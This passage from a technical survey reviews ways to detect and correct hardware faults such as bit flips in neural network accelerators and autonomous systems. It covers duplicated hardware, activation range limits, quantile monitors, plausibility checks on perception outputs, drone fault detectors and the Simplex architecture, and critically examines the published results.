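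If the results differ, both copies repeat the operation from the last stored checkpoint. If they now agree, the hardware classifies the fault as transient and continues. If they still differ, it treats the fault as permanent, switches to the reserve copies and uses their results to find which active copy is wrong. The hardware replaces a corrupted weight with the value from a reserve copy. It cannot repair a broken multiplier, so in that case it also requests maintenance.

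Replacing the weight should work after a bit flip, because the memory cell still works. It should not work if the cell is stuck, because the cell would not hold the new value. Suvizi and Venkataramani list stuck bits in memory among the faults they correct this way, but a simulation that changes a stored value only once would not reveal this problem.

Detection and repair together took 40 nanoseconds for a transient fault and 120 for a permanent one. A complete run of the network takes 0.95 milliseconds, so the delay is between 0.004% and 0.013%. (The abstract gives two other percentages, about 0.08% and less than 0.001%, and neither matches these times.)

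The design appears to need few resources partly because the FPGA is so large. The complete system uses less than 2% of the chip's logic, but that is 5.4 times as much logic as the network needs alone, and it uses almost four times as many memory blocks. The network was LeNet-5, a small image classifier, processing 32×32-pixel images. Four copies of a modern object detector might not fit on the chip.

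There is little evidence on how reliable the system is. Suvizi and Venkataramani report that it recovered in every scenario they simulated, but not how many faults they injected or what share it caught. They simulated faults only in the network's layers, although a fault in the shared comparator or the input image could defeat the system.

### Emulated Integrity Replica

A newer design avoids the extra circuits by using the ordinary processor that many programmable chips also contain. In *Emulated Integrity Replica*, Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026) run two software models of the accelerator on that processor. The faster one, Rabbit, recalculates selected results and compares them with the accelerator's. If they differ, the slower one, Tortoise, simulates the circuit gate by gate from the last good checkpoint to work out the state the accelerator should have reached. The system then writes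 this state into the accelerator, which continues from there.

Rabbit is usually too slow to check everything. In one layer of LeNet-5, it can check only 311 of 4,096 multiplications in the time the accelerator takes to calculate the whole layer. The team ranked the multiplications by the size of their products and found that all the faults that changed the classifier's answer were in the top 30%. Checking only these multiplications gave a detection rate of at least 95%. But the check still takes 0.17 milliseconds, about four times as long as the layer, so checking every layer of every frame this way would slow the network considerably. The 30% figure comes from one small network, and the team warns against using it for others.

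Across 11 test circuits, full duplication at least doubled the programmable logic in use and nearly doubled its power consumption. The replica added almost no logic. The power figures cover only the programmable part of the chip, not the processor that runs the two models, so the comparison seems to favour the replica.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Save the accelerator's state | 31.5 ms |
| Compare it with Rabbit | 39.3 ms |
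| Calculate the correct state with Tortoise | 31.9 ms |
| Write it back | 5.7 ms |

If the steps run one after another, they take 108 milliseconds, or about three camera frames. Malik and colleagues describe the interruption as a few milliseconds, which fits only the last step. Tortoise also needs a checkpoint from before the fault, although the team describes the state as being saved only afterward. A car would therefore have to save the state regularly, and each save takes almost as long as one frame. Larger circuits could take much longer to repair. Tortoise took 359 milliseconds to simulate a convolutional layer that the accelerator finishes in 0.27 milliseconds, so replaying that layer in full would exceed the 200 milliseconds in the earlier example.

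The design covers only transient faults and relies on the processor and external memory working correctly. The team injected faults by changing the saved copy of the accelerator's state. This tests the comparison and the repair, but not whether a fault in the running circuit would show up in that copy. If a multiplier were permanently damaged, writing back the correct state would help only until the multiplier produced its next wrong result.

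## Monitors inside the network

A watchdog cannot detect a wrong value that arrives on time, and comparing two full copies of a network takes twice the memory. Checking the network's activations can reveal wrong values using fewer resources. Most harmful bit flips make one number enormous, and the activations calculated from it usually become enormous too. A monitor that stores how large each layer's activations normally get can therefore catch many faults without repeating any calculation.

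### Recording and enforcing limits

Geissler and colleagues base their safety case on range supervision. Before deployment, engineers run the network on fault-free data and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. During operation, the software compares every activation with its layer's limits. It can clamp an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, replace it with zero, or leave it unchanged and raise an alarm. Clamping and zeroing reduce the damage, but the fault goes unreported unless the software also raises an alarm.

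Suppose a layer's recorded limits are 0 and 10, and one of its activations should be 4. A weight of 0.5 multiplied by an input of 1.5 contributes 0.75 to that total, and other products contribute the remaining 3.25. The table shows what three bit flips do.

| Flipped bit | Activation becomes | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit of the weight | 2.6 × 10^38 | Caught, then clamped to 10 or set to 0 |
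| Lowest exponent bit of the weight | 4.75 | Missed |
| Top exponent bit of the activation itself | 1.2 × 10^−38 | Missed |

Doubling the weight to 1.0 changes the activation by less than a fifth, which the network will probably tolerate. The last case could be more serious, because a strong activation has dropped almost to zero, which is a normal value for this layer.

The software also needs a separate test for NaN, which never registers as exceeding a limit.

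### Ranger

The best-known version is Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) describe in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. It clamps values to limits recorded on a random 20% of the training images. Recording them took about an hour for the largest network, the image classifier VGG16.

Ranger checks the output of each activation function, but a fault can also occur between two of them. Suppose one activation function has a limit of 10, the next has a limit of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them changes a 2 to 1,026. The next check reduces this only to 1,000, which is still 500 times too large. Pooling cannot produce a value larger than its inputs, so Ranger also applies the limit of 10 to the pooling step. It does the same for steps that only rearrange or join activations.

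Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, flipping single bits in the results of the networks' operations. In the classifiers, the share of faults that silently corrupted the answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44%. The initial rate is higher than the few percent typical of floating-point networks because they used a 32-bit fixed-point format, in which many bits can cause a large error. With a 16-bit fixed-point format, the average across all eight networks fell from 15.11% to 0.93%.

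Steering networks were harder to protect. In the Comma.ai steering network, the corruption rate averaged over four error thresholds fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. The rate for Nvidia's Dave network fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%, because its last step, which converts the result to an angle, magnifies small errors. The paper's headline average for steering, a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, appears to use a version of Dave that the team retrained to avoid this conversion.

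The 97% reduction excludes faults in the final layer of each network. The team did not inject faults there because limits on that layer had not helped. They suggested duplicating the layer instead, since it is a tiny part of the network. Schmedding and colleagues also found that faults in the last layers of Learning by Cheating caused crashes despite Ranger.

Ranger did not lower the accuracy of any of the eight networks on fault-free data. It increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.53% on average. The measured running time rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, probably because the checks also read and write data.

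Tighter limits catch more faults but alter more healthy values. For the retrained Dave network, the team tried a limit that covered 99.9% of the recorded values instead of all of them. The share of corruptions that changed the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. The average steering error on healthy hardware rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, which the team calls a marginal loss. But the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose by 41%, so the tighter limit probably made the steering error much larger on a few frames.

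### Clamping or zeroing

Earlier work had set excessive values to zero. *FT-ClipAct* (2019), by Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, combined zeroing with an algorithm that tunes each limit, and reported that this improved VGG-16's accuracy by 68.92% when one bit in 100,000 was faulty. Chen and colleagues tried zeroing on VGG-16 and rejected it because the network then got three out of five images wrong.

Those five images are probably the same five, out of 50,000, whose activations exceeded a limit without any fault. If so, zeroing reduced overall accuracy by only 0.006 percentage points. The false alarms would be a more serious problem, because one in every 10,000 images is about 11 an hour at 30 frames per second.

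In tests for their 2021 safety case, Geissler and colleagues compared clamping and zeroing with three more complex repairs that work on feature maps, the grids of activations that the filters produce.

- *Rescaling* compresses the excessive values in a feature map into the normal range, so that their relative sizes survive.
- *Backflip* estimates which bit flipped. It sets a value to 0 if it exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 2^64, to 2 if it exceeds the limit by a smaller factor of more than 2, and to the limit itself otherwise.
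- *Averaging* replaces the excessive values with the average of the layer's healthy feature maps.

The table shows how often one flipped bit changed a classifier's answer, first for weight faults and then for activation faults. The team injected faults only into the sign and exponent bits, so the rates are about four times higher than for flips in randomly chosen bits.

| Repair | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
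|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% / 4.7% | 11.8% / 5.0% | 10.9% / 3.8% |
| Clamping (Ranger) | 2.5% / 0.0% | 8.3% / 0.0% | 5.0% / 0.3% |
| Zeroing | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Backflip | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Averaging | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.5% |
| Rescaling | 0.4% / 0.3% | 0.8% / 0.2% | 1.6% / 1.0% |

Clamping works well for activation faults, the type Chen and colleagues tested, but poorly for weight faults. A corrupted activation affects one point in a feature map, and clamping leaves that point somewhat too high. A corrupted weight affects nearly the whole map, so clamping sets large areas to the maximum, as if the filter's pattern appeared everywhere in the image. Zeroing removes the pattern instead, and a classifier can usually work without one of its patterns. Since weight faults also last longer, zeroing is the better default for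 unprotected weight memory, provided that healthy values very rarely exceed the limits.

A repair could still do harm if the remaining mistakes were worse than before. Geissler and colleagues checked this with a ResNet-50 that classifies road users in traffic-camera images. They counted a mistake as critical if the network classified a pedestrian or cyclist as a vehicle, or any road user as background. Without protection, 2.8% of weight faults and 2.2% of activation faults caused a critical mistake. With zeroing, both rates rounded to zero, and none of the repairs made the remaining mistakes more likely to be critical.

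### Limits as an alarm

In the same experiments, the team measured how well the limits detect faults, which is the detection term in the team's risk formula. For this test, the team flipped random bits among all 32. When a weight fault changed the answer, at least one activation exceeded a limit in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases. For activation faults that changed the answer, the range was 99.4% to 100%. The camera detector in the earlier budget needs 98.3% coverage, so these rates would be enough if object detectors behaved like these classifiers.

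Few alarms for weight faults were unnecessary, as over 99% came with either a wrong answer or an invalid number. Activation faults caused more unnecessary alarms, and in VGG-16 about 18% of the alarms came in runs where the answer stayed correct. These percentages include only runs with an injected fault. The monitor raised no alarms on the fault-free test images, but a test of about 1,000 images rules out only false alarm rates above roughly 0.3% per image.

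Some very large errors never triggered the alarm. About 3.1% of random flips hit the top exponent bit, but only 1.9% to 2.7% of weight faults pushed an activation beyond its limit. Negative weights probably explain much of the gap. If a flip changes a weight from −0.5 to −1.7 × 10^38, the sums that include it become very large negative numbers, which the activation function turns into zeros. Faults that kept activations within their limits changed the network's answer in at most 0.02% of cases.

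This evidence comes from memory faults. The logic faults that Tung and colleagues simulated mostly produced zeros and ordinary numbers, many of which would probably stay within the limits. The coverage of range supervision for a defective multiplier is therefore unknown and could be much lower than 99%. The checksum tests on matrix multiplication are better suited to such errors.

### Limits for transformers

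Transformers need limits in more places than convolutional networks do. In a convolutional network, an activation function normally follows each large multiplication, so a check at that function catches an error early. An attention block has several linear layers (plain matrix multiplications) with no such function after them. It does have softmax, but restricting its output would interfere with attention.

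*Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) adds limits to the linear layers inside a transformer's attention blocks and sets excessive values, infinities and NaN to zero. The researchers tested it on two transformer-based object detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, with everyday and traffic images, flipping only sign and exponent bits. In DINO-DETR, the share of images with a changed detection or an invalid number fell to nearly 0% for activation faults and to less than about 3% for weight faults. Ranger and a method that zeroes values only at activation functions both did worse.

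The abstract's claim that the method reduces faulty results to 0% is true only of activation faults. A 3% rate for flips in nine of the 32 bits is equivalent to about 0.8% of random flips. At the budget's 2,000 FIT for weight faults, that would leave up to 17 FIT of corruption, compared with an allotment of 1 FIT.

Zeroing did not work as well in Lite-DETR. For that model, the team zeroed excessive values after activation functions but clamped them in the linear layers, which reduced the rate for activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. The best repair therefore depends on the architecture, so engineers have to test it on the actual model. In a small experiment, limiting two of the four linear layers in each attention block worked about as well as limiting all four. Syed and colleagues expect little overhead but did not report running times.

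*Not All Errors Are Equal*, by Huang, Di and Li (2026), suggests where range limits might matter most in language models, although the team did not test such limits. They flipped bits in three models on 13 tasks. Accuracy fell most when the fault was in the last three or four transformer blocks, because few layers remained to dampen the error. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the layer that compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one. One of the team's proposals is to calculate the first word of an answer twice and compare the results. This caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed that word by 3.4%.

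*TrainSDC* (2026) describes two alarms that run inside language models during training. One recalculates part of the attention step, and the other checks the model's residual connections. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. They caught 71% of the injected corruptions in one model and 63% in another. These rates rose to 86% and 78% when 100,000 numbers were corrupted, and fell to 43% and 41% when only ten were. The rates count every injected fault, so some of the missed corruptions may have been harmless.

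### Low-precision formats

Range supervision works best with number formats where faults create obviously abnormal values. Huang, Di and Li rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is far below the 1.7 × 10^38 that the same flip produces in 32-bit floating point but still far above a typical limit. In one of the language models, flipping that top bit reduced accuracy on a reading test to 63%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%.

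With 8-bit integers, the effect of a flipped bit in a weight often stays within the limits. In the earlier example, where the activation should be 4, a flip would change it by no more than about 0.75 if the largest weight in the group were 0.5, and would probably do little harm. The limits should still catch a flip that greatly enlarges the group's floating-point scale factor. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit formats but did not test it, so an engineer whose chip uses 8-bit integers would need to do so.

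Switching number formats to gain resilience is not always worthwhile. Huang, Di and Li converted the most sensitive layers of one model from float16 to 8-bit integers. With an injected fault, the model's accuracy on a science test rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but without a fault it fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. Nearly every run is fault-free, so the change would make the model slightly less accurate overall.

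### Limits for individual numbers

A layer's limits must allow for its largest activation, so a 4 that shrinks almost to zero stays within them. Ko and colleagues' memory protection, RangeGuard, instead tracks the approximate size of every stored number. When the chip writes a number to memory, the memory controller assigns it to a range. In one example, the ranges are below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. The controller then calculates error-correcting check bits for the range labels, not for the numbers themselves.

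When the chip reads the data, the controller works out the labels again. A 4 that has shrunk to 10^−38 now belongs in the lowest range, which contradicts the check bits. The controller restores the label and replaces the number with 4, a typical value for the range from 4 to 8. A 7 would also come back as 4, but that error is not dangerous.

Labels are so short that 16 check bits can repair two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers in a block of eight. Current GPU memories already reserve 16 bits per block for ECC, so the method needs no extra storage. However, it requires a new memory controller, and it leaves small errors uncorrected if they stay within a range. It cannot detect arithmetic errors, because the controller would calculate the label from a number that was already wrong.

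*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, 2025) describes a simpler option for weights. Like *SANAI*, it stores parity in the lowest bit of each weight, and the software sets a weight to zero if its parity is wrong. Most weights in these models are close to zero, so zeroing one usually does little damage. The method needs no recorded limits, but like any parity check it misses two flips in the same weight.

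### The quantile monitor

In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) look at the distribution of a layer's activations as well as the extremes. They noticed that a memory fault usually makes a few activations very large, while a noisy image shifts many activations slightly. Checking only the maximum activation reveals the first pattern but often misses the second.

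The monitor works in four steps. It first adds up all the activations in each feature map, so a layer with 256 filters produces 256 sums. It then sorts these sums and takes 11 percentiles: the minimum, the 10th, the 20th and so on up to the maximum. For example, a layer with three filters and sums of 2, 4 and 6 has a minimum of 2, a median of 4 and a maximum of 6. If a memory fault raises the largest sum to 50, the maximum rises to 50 but the median stays at 4. If noise adds 1 to every sum, all the percentiles rise by 1.

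Next, the monitor compares each percentile *q* with the lowest and highest values recorded for it on fault-free data, *q*_min and *q*_max. If *q* is at least *q*_min, the result is

feature = ½ × [1 + tanh((*q* − *q*_max) / |*q*_max|)],

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If *q* is below *q*_min, the formula is the same with (*q*_min − *q*) / |*q*_min| inside the brackets. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The feature always lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds 0.5 when the percentile is outside its recorded limits.

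With an upper limit of 10 and a lower limit below 6, three observed values give these features:

| Observed value | (*q* − 10) / 10 | tanh | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.4 | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 |

A value of 10^38 would give a feature of 1.0, nearly the same as for a value of 50. This is useful because the classifier in the last step doesn't have to handle extremely large inputs.

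That classifier is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a feature of the maximum in a certain layer is above 0.9. An engineer can read the tree and see why it raised an alarm. The team also tried small neural networks in place of the tree. For YOLOv3 on the KITTI traffic images, the best of them had a precision of 91.7%, compared with 97.3% for the tree.

### Results and running time

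The team tested the monitor on three object detectors and two image classifiers. The faults were single bit flips in memory and noise, blur or low contrast in the images. The tree had to recognise runs in which the fault silently corrupted the network's output. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of corrupted outputs that the monitor caught. The full monitor uses all 11 percentiles from every convolutional layer, and the reduced one uses only the most informative features.

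| Network and data | Full monitor: precision / recall | Features | Reduced monitor: precision / recall | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 96.1% / 98.4% | 825 | 93.4% / 96.7% | 2 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 97.4% / 99.2% | 825 | 92.0% / 96.8% | 3 |
| SSD, COCO | 96.6% / 98.3% | 429 | 94.9% / 95.9% | 3 |
| SSD, KITTI | 96.2% / 98.6% | 429 | 92.1% / 98.2% | 2 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 96.9% / 98.0% | 781 | 96.5% / 98.2% | 2 |
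| RetinaNet, KITTI | 97.5% / 98.7% | 781 | 95.9% / 98.9% | 2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 97.6% / 99.4% | 583 | 96.7% / 99.5% | 3 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 97.3% / 99.0% | 55 | 95.0% / 98.8% | 4 |

Two to four features are therefore often enough to keep at least 95% of the full monitor's precision and recall, the team's threshold for accepting a reduced monitor. But with fewer features, a larger share of the alarms can be wrong. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, that share rose from 2.6% to 8%.

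The reduced monitor added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors, 10.7% to that of ResNet-50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet. The classifiers do much less computation per image than the detectors, so the same kind of check takes up a larger share of their running time. These times come from a desktop computer with a powerful GPU processing ten images at once. The overhead could be quite different on a car's computer processing one frame at a time.

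### Telling memory faults from noisy images

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. The quantile monitor can usually distinguish a memory fault from a damaged image by checking one layer near the end of the network and another in the first half.

Damage to an image is present from the first layer onward, so it shifts percentiles in both the early and the late layer, usually by a small amount. A fault has no effect on the layers before it, so a memory fault halfway through the network leaves the early layer's percentiles normal and makes the late layer's extreme. Detecting such a fault therefore requires the late check. If the fault is in one of the first layers, the early percentiles also change, but typically the highest one jumps hugely instead of many shifting slightly.

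The full monitor classified faults as memory or image faults with average precision above 95% and average recall above 94%. Its most common misclassification was a false report of noise. In ResNet-50, only about 76% of noise alarms were correct.

For a hardware safety budget, the recall for memory faults matters more than the average, and it was lower, at 90.6% for RetinaNet on COCO. At that rate, the monitor would miss 5.6 of the camera detector's 60 FIT. Some of the misses may have been memory faults that the monitor reported as noise, which would still raise an alarm but could trigger the wrong repair.

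### How far the quantile results carry over

Random bit flips rarely corrupt the output, so the team added many injections in the three highest exponent bits to collect enough examples. This speeds up training but makes extreme values more common in the test. The distortion is probably small for weight faults, because flips in the top exponent bit caused at least 99.5% of the silent corruptions from weight faults in the 2021 experiments. For activation faults, that share was 96% in ResNet-50 but only 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet. Less extreme errors therefore matter more for activation faults, and the accelerated test may overstate the recall for them.

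Precision depends even more on how the team assembled the data, which contained about two faulty runs for every clean one. At that ratio, 96% precision and 98% recall could mean false alarms on as many as 8% of the clean runs, or more than two a second at 30 frames per second. The true rate may be much lower, since some wrong alarms probably came from runs with harmless faults. The published precision is not enough to determine the rate, so an engineer should measure it separately on many hours of fault-free driving.

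The tree was also trained on the same kinds of damage used in the test. Rain on the lens or a broken multiplier might produce a pattern absent from its training data. Many zeros from a faulty circuit could shift the middle percentiles enough to raise an alarm, which would be an advantage over simple limits, but the tests did not include such faults.

### FACER and Dr. DNA

FACER, a monitor that Schorn and Gauerhof presented in 2020, also uses feature maps. Like related methods, it passes a trace of every feature map to a small neural network trained to recognise abnormal patterns. Such a network can combine thousands of values in ways a person would not think of, but its decisions are hard to explain in a safety case. The traces also grow with the size of the monitored network.

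Geissler and colleagues compared the running times of the quantile monitors and feature-map tracing. The reduced quantile monitor was more than 10% faster for every network and saved up to about 10 milliseconds per image, almost a third of the time available per frame at 30 frames per second. The full quantile monitor was also faster, except on AlexNet. The team reports better precision and recall than an earlier tracing method by Schorn and colleagues, but that method's published results cover only image classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

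A trained detector needs examples of faults, which can take a lot of work to produce. Chen and colleagues note that a fault could corrupt any of more than 30 million values while VGG16 processes one image. They report that the earlier method by Schorn and colleagues corrects 67% of silent corruptions at an overhead of about 1%, while Ranger corrects 97% at 0.5%. Their table also lists a detector based on unusually large activations, which caught 99.5% but had a false alarm rate above 30%. These figures come from different experiments, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that simple limits are a sensible first choice, because recording them takes only fault-free data.

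Dr. DNA detects faults from the distribution of activations, as the quantile monitor does, and reduces their effect, as Ranger does. It does both using typical signatures of silent corruption, which its developers extracted from these distributions, and it detects faults early in a run. They tested it on three vision tasks with five datasets. As with the other monitors, an assessor should ask which faults they injected and how many hours of fault-free operation they tested.

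### New limits after every model update

Recorded limits are specific to a network's weights and the kind of data it processes. In the 2021 experiments, the upper limits of ResNet-50's layers ranged from 1 to 45 on ImageNet, and from 1 to 19 after the network was retrained for the traffic-camera images. AlexNet's limits on ImageNet ranged from 65 to 170.

Outdated limits can be too high or too low. If an update reduced a layer's largest normal activation from 45 to 19, a corrupted value of 40 would pass the old limit undetected. If the update instead raised the maximum from 19 to 45, the old limit would clip healthy activations, cause false alarms and possibly make the network less accurate. Nothing would crash in either case, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

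Engineers should therefore record the limits again after retraining, after converting the weights to another number format, and after any change to the camera or image processing that alters the network's inputs. They also need to repeat the fault-injection tests, because a monitor's coverage depends on how far normal values lie below the limits. For a quantile monitor, they also need to train a new decision tree. Syed and colleagues found that the same kinds of layers were vulnerable across their datasets, so the best positions for the checks may stay the same even when the limits change.

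The limits also need protection, because they are stored numbers. If the top exponent bit of a limit of 1.5 flips, the limit becomes NaN, and a simple comparison against it will never raise an alarm. A checksum over the limits would detect this latent fault, and so would regularly feeding the monitor a value it should reject.

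## Monitors on outputs and behaviour

A monitor can check whether an output is believable without knowing how an error arose. If a pedestrian seems to jump ten metres between two camera frames, something has gone wrong, whether the cause is a flipped bit, a software bug or a misread shadow. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) tried this with roadside sensors at a German highway and a city intersection, comparing the objects they detected with expected behaviour. Limits on how fast a pedestrian can move stay the same when developers retrain the network, unlike limits on the network's activations.

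### Consistency over time and physical limits

The simplest check compares successive frames. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe one monitor that raises an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing, and another that learns the usual apparent size of objects in each part of the image. Such checks suit brief errors but do not catch the steady false objects, lasting most of a 15-frame window, that Qutub and colleagues produced with stuck bits.

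Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, added physical limits and a second sensor to catch position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 metres per second. A position error of that size can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and the speed error is roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

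Their motion check calculates an object's acceleration and turn rate from two successive measurements, then predicts where the object should be at the second one. It raises an alarm if the acceleration or turn rate is physically unrealistic, or if the measured position is too far from the prediction. The smallest sudden speed error that the acceleration limit can catch is

*a*_max × δ*t* + √2 × Δ*v*,

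where *a*_max is the limit, δ*t* is the time between measurements and Δ*v* is the uncertainty of each speed measurement. With a limit of 8 m/s², an interval of 0.1 seconds and an uncertainty of 1 m/s, this gives 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 m/s, which is below the target of 3.

A constant speed error is harder to catch because it implies no acceleration. If the system measures a car's speed as 15 m/s when it is 10 m/s, the car will be half a metre short of its predicted position after 0.1 seconds, which could be measurement noise. After half a second, the gap is 2.5 metres. A corrupted weight is more likely than a brief fault to cause constant errors. If the weight shifts an object's position by the same amount in every frame, the object's motion looks normal and the check misses the error.

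A monitor can check the objects a car reports against a second sensor. It divides the ground around the car into cells and uses lidar to estimate whether each one contains an obstacle. A reported object with no occupied cells beneath it is probably a false detection, and occupied cells outside every reported object suggest a missed one. The check reliably detects position errors only when they make an object seem too far away. Errors that make an object seem too close are harder to detect, but they usually make the car more cautious.

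Buerkle and colleagues report high precision and recall in the CARLA simulator. They injected position and speed errors into the simulator's exact object list, so a real detector with less accurate bounding boxes could cause more false alarms.

### Bit flips in a drone's software

Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, tested plausibility checks against bit flips. Their simulated drone uses a depth camera to build a three-dimensional map of occupied space, checks for collisions, plans a path and follows it with a PID controller. None of these programs is a neural network, so the results apply more to the software around a network than to the network itself.

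In each drone flight, the experiment flipped one bit in a register that a single instruction was using. It excluded the processor's control logic, and it excluded memory on the assumption that memory had error-correcting codes (ECC). It also left crashes to the drone's middleware, the Robot Operating System, which restarts a crashed program automatically.

*Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of the work, shows that testing one program at a time can be misleading. The mapping program had the highest rate of silent corruption when each program was tested in isolation with 5,000 injected faults, but faults in it had almost no effect on complete flights. If a fault marks one occupied cell as free, the cells around it are still marked as occupied, so the drone still avoids the obstacle. Faults in planning and control lengthened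 flights by up to 57.3% and reduced the success rate by up to 8 percentage points, although with 100 flights per program that drop is barely distinguishable from chance.

The team then tested two detectors in four environments, with 100 fault-free flights and 300 for each of the other settings. A flight succeeded if the drone reached its destination without a collision.

| Environment | No fault | Fault, no detector | Fault, Gaussian detector | Fault, autoencoder |
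|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Dense obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

Across the four environments, the Gaussian detector prevented between 74% and 90% of the failures that the faults added, and the autoencoder prevented between 92% and 100%. The published headline figures of 89.6% and 100% are the best results from any environment. The samples are also small, with the faults causing only about eight failures in 300 flights in the farm environment.

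The detectors also shortened delays in successful flights. The next table shows how much longer the slowest flight took because of a fault. The detector values come from subtracting the reported improvements, which appear to be percentage points.

| Environment | No detector | Gaussian detector | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 74% | 17% | 10% |
| Farm | 74% | 11% | 6% |
| Sparse obstacles | 63% | 14% | 5% |
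| Dense obstacles | 93% | 35% | 20% |

Both detectors did worst among dense obstacles, where the drone often has to turn sharply and normal values vary more.

### How the two detectors work

The detectors monitor values that pass between the programs, such as the time to a collision and the coordinates of the next waypoint. They store only the sign and exponent of each 64-bit number as an integer, and calculate how much it has changed since the last reading. When a coordinate moves from 5.0 to 5.2 metres, the exponent stays the same and the change is zero. A flip in one of the exponent bits changes the integer by between 1 and 1,024.

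The Gaussian detector learns the usual size of these changes for each value separately. After the *k*-th reading *x*_*k*, it updates the mean *M* and a running total *S*:

*M*_*k* = *M*_(*k*−1) + (*x*_*k* − *M*_(*k*−1)) / *k*

*S*_*k* = *S*_(*k*−1) + (*x*_*k* − *M*_(*k*−1)) × (*x*_*k* − *M*_*k*)

The standard deviation is √(*S*_*k* / (*k* − 1)). For the readings 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, *S* is 8 and the standard deviation is 2. With a limit of three standard deviations, the detector would raise an alarm for any reading below −2 or above 10. The method needs little memory because it does not store old readings.

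The autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses 13 values into three numbers and then reconstructs the original 13 from them. The team trained it on fault-free flights in 100 random environments. If the values are not related to each other as they were in those flights, the reconstruction is poor and the detector raises an alarm. The detector can therefore detect an unusual combination of values even when each value is within its normal range.

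After an alarm from the Gaussian detector, the drone repeats the affected stage with fresh data, which takes about 289 milliseconds for the map and 83 for the path. After an alarm from the autoencoder, it repeats only the control stage, discarding the suspicious waypoint and fetching the next one in 0.46 milliseconds. Mainly for this reason, the autoencoder added at most 0.0062% to the computing time, while the Gaussian detector added up to 2.22%. Both add much less overhead than redundant execution. The team estimated that tripling the hardware would make a small commercial drone's flights take 1.91 times as long, because of the extra weight and power.

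The overhead also suggests that the Gaussian detector raised many false alarms. Repeating the planning stage took about 1% of the time. If that means 1% of a 115-second flight, the drone recalculated its path about 14 times, although each flight had only one fault. The published results do not include a false alarm rate.

Both detectors ignore the mantissa, so they can miss some errors. Flipping the top mantissa bit of a coordinate, for example, can turn 40 metres into 56 without changing the exponent. An error of 16 metres could matter to a drone near a wall, although the team considered mantissa flips insignificant. The detectors could also miss a permanent fault. Because they respond to changes, a value that has been wrong since take-off may never trigger an alarm.

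### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture adds a simple controller that can take over if the complex software keeps producing dangerous commands even when calculations are repeated. It grew out of work on industrial control at Carnegie Mellon University, including *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a decision module checks its commands and switches to the simple controller when they become unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this design is attractive for certification because engineers can concentrate on verifying the simple controller and the switching logic, and leave the complex controller unverified.

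The design works only if the switch happens while a safe action still exists. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can also keep the system safe from then on. A car ten metres from a wall and driving towards it at 72 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can no longer stop in time. The decision module must switch to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of recoverable states. A common method is to shrink that set by the furthest the system could move in one time step.

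*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable set as the main constraint on the switching logic. A set that is too small makes the simple controller take over needlessly, while one that is too large makes it take over too late.

Returning control to the neural network also needs care. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to a neural network and retrain it after a mistake. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the simple controller so that the system can stabilise before control returns. Neither measure is sufficient after a hardware fault, because a stable vehicle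 can still have a damaged chip, and retraining would try to correct a network whose original weights were fine.

### A braking example

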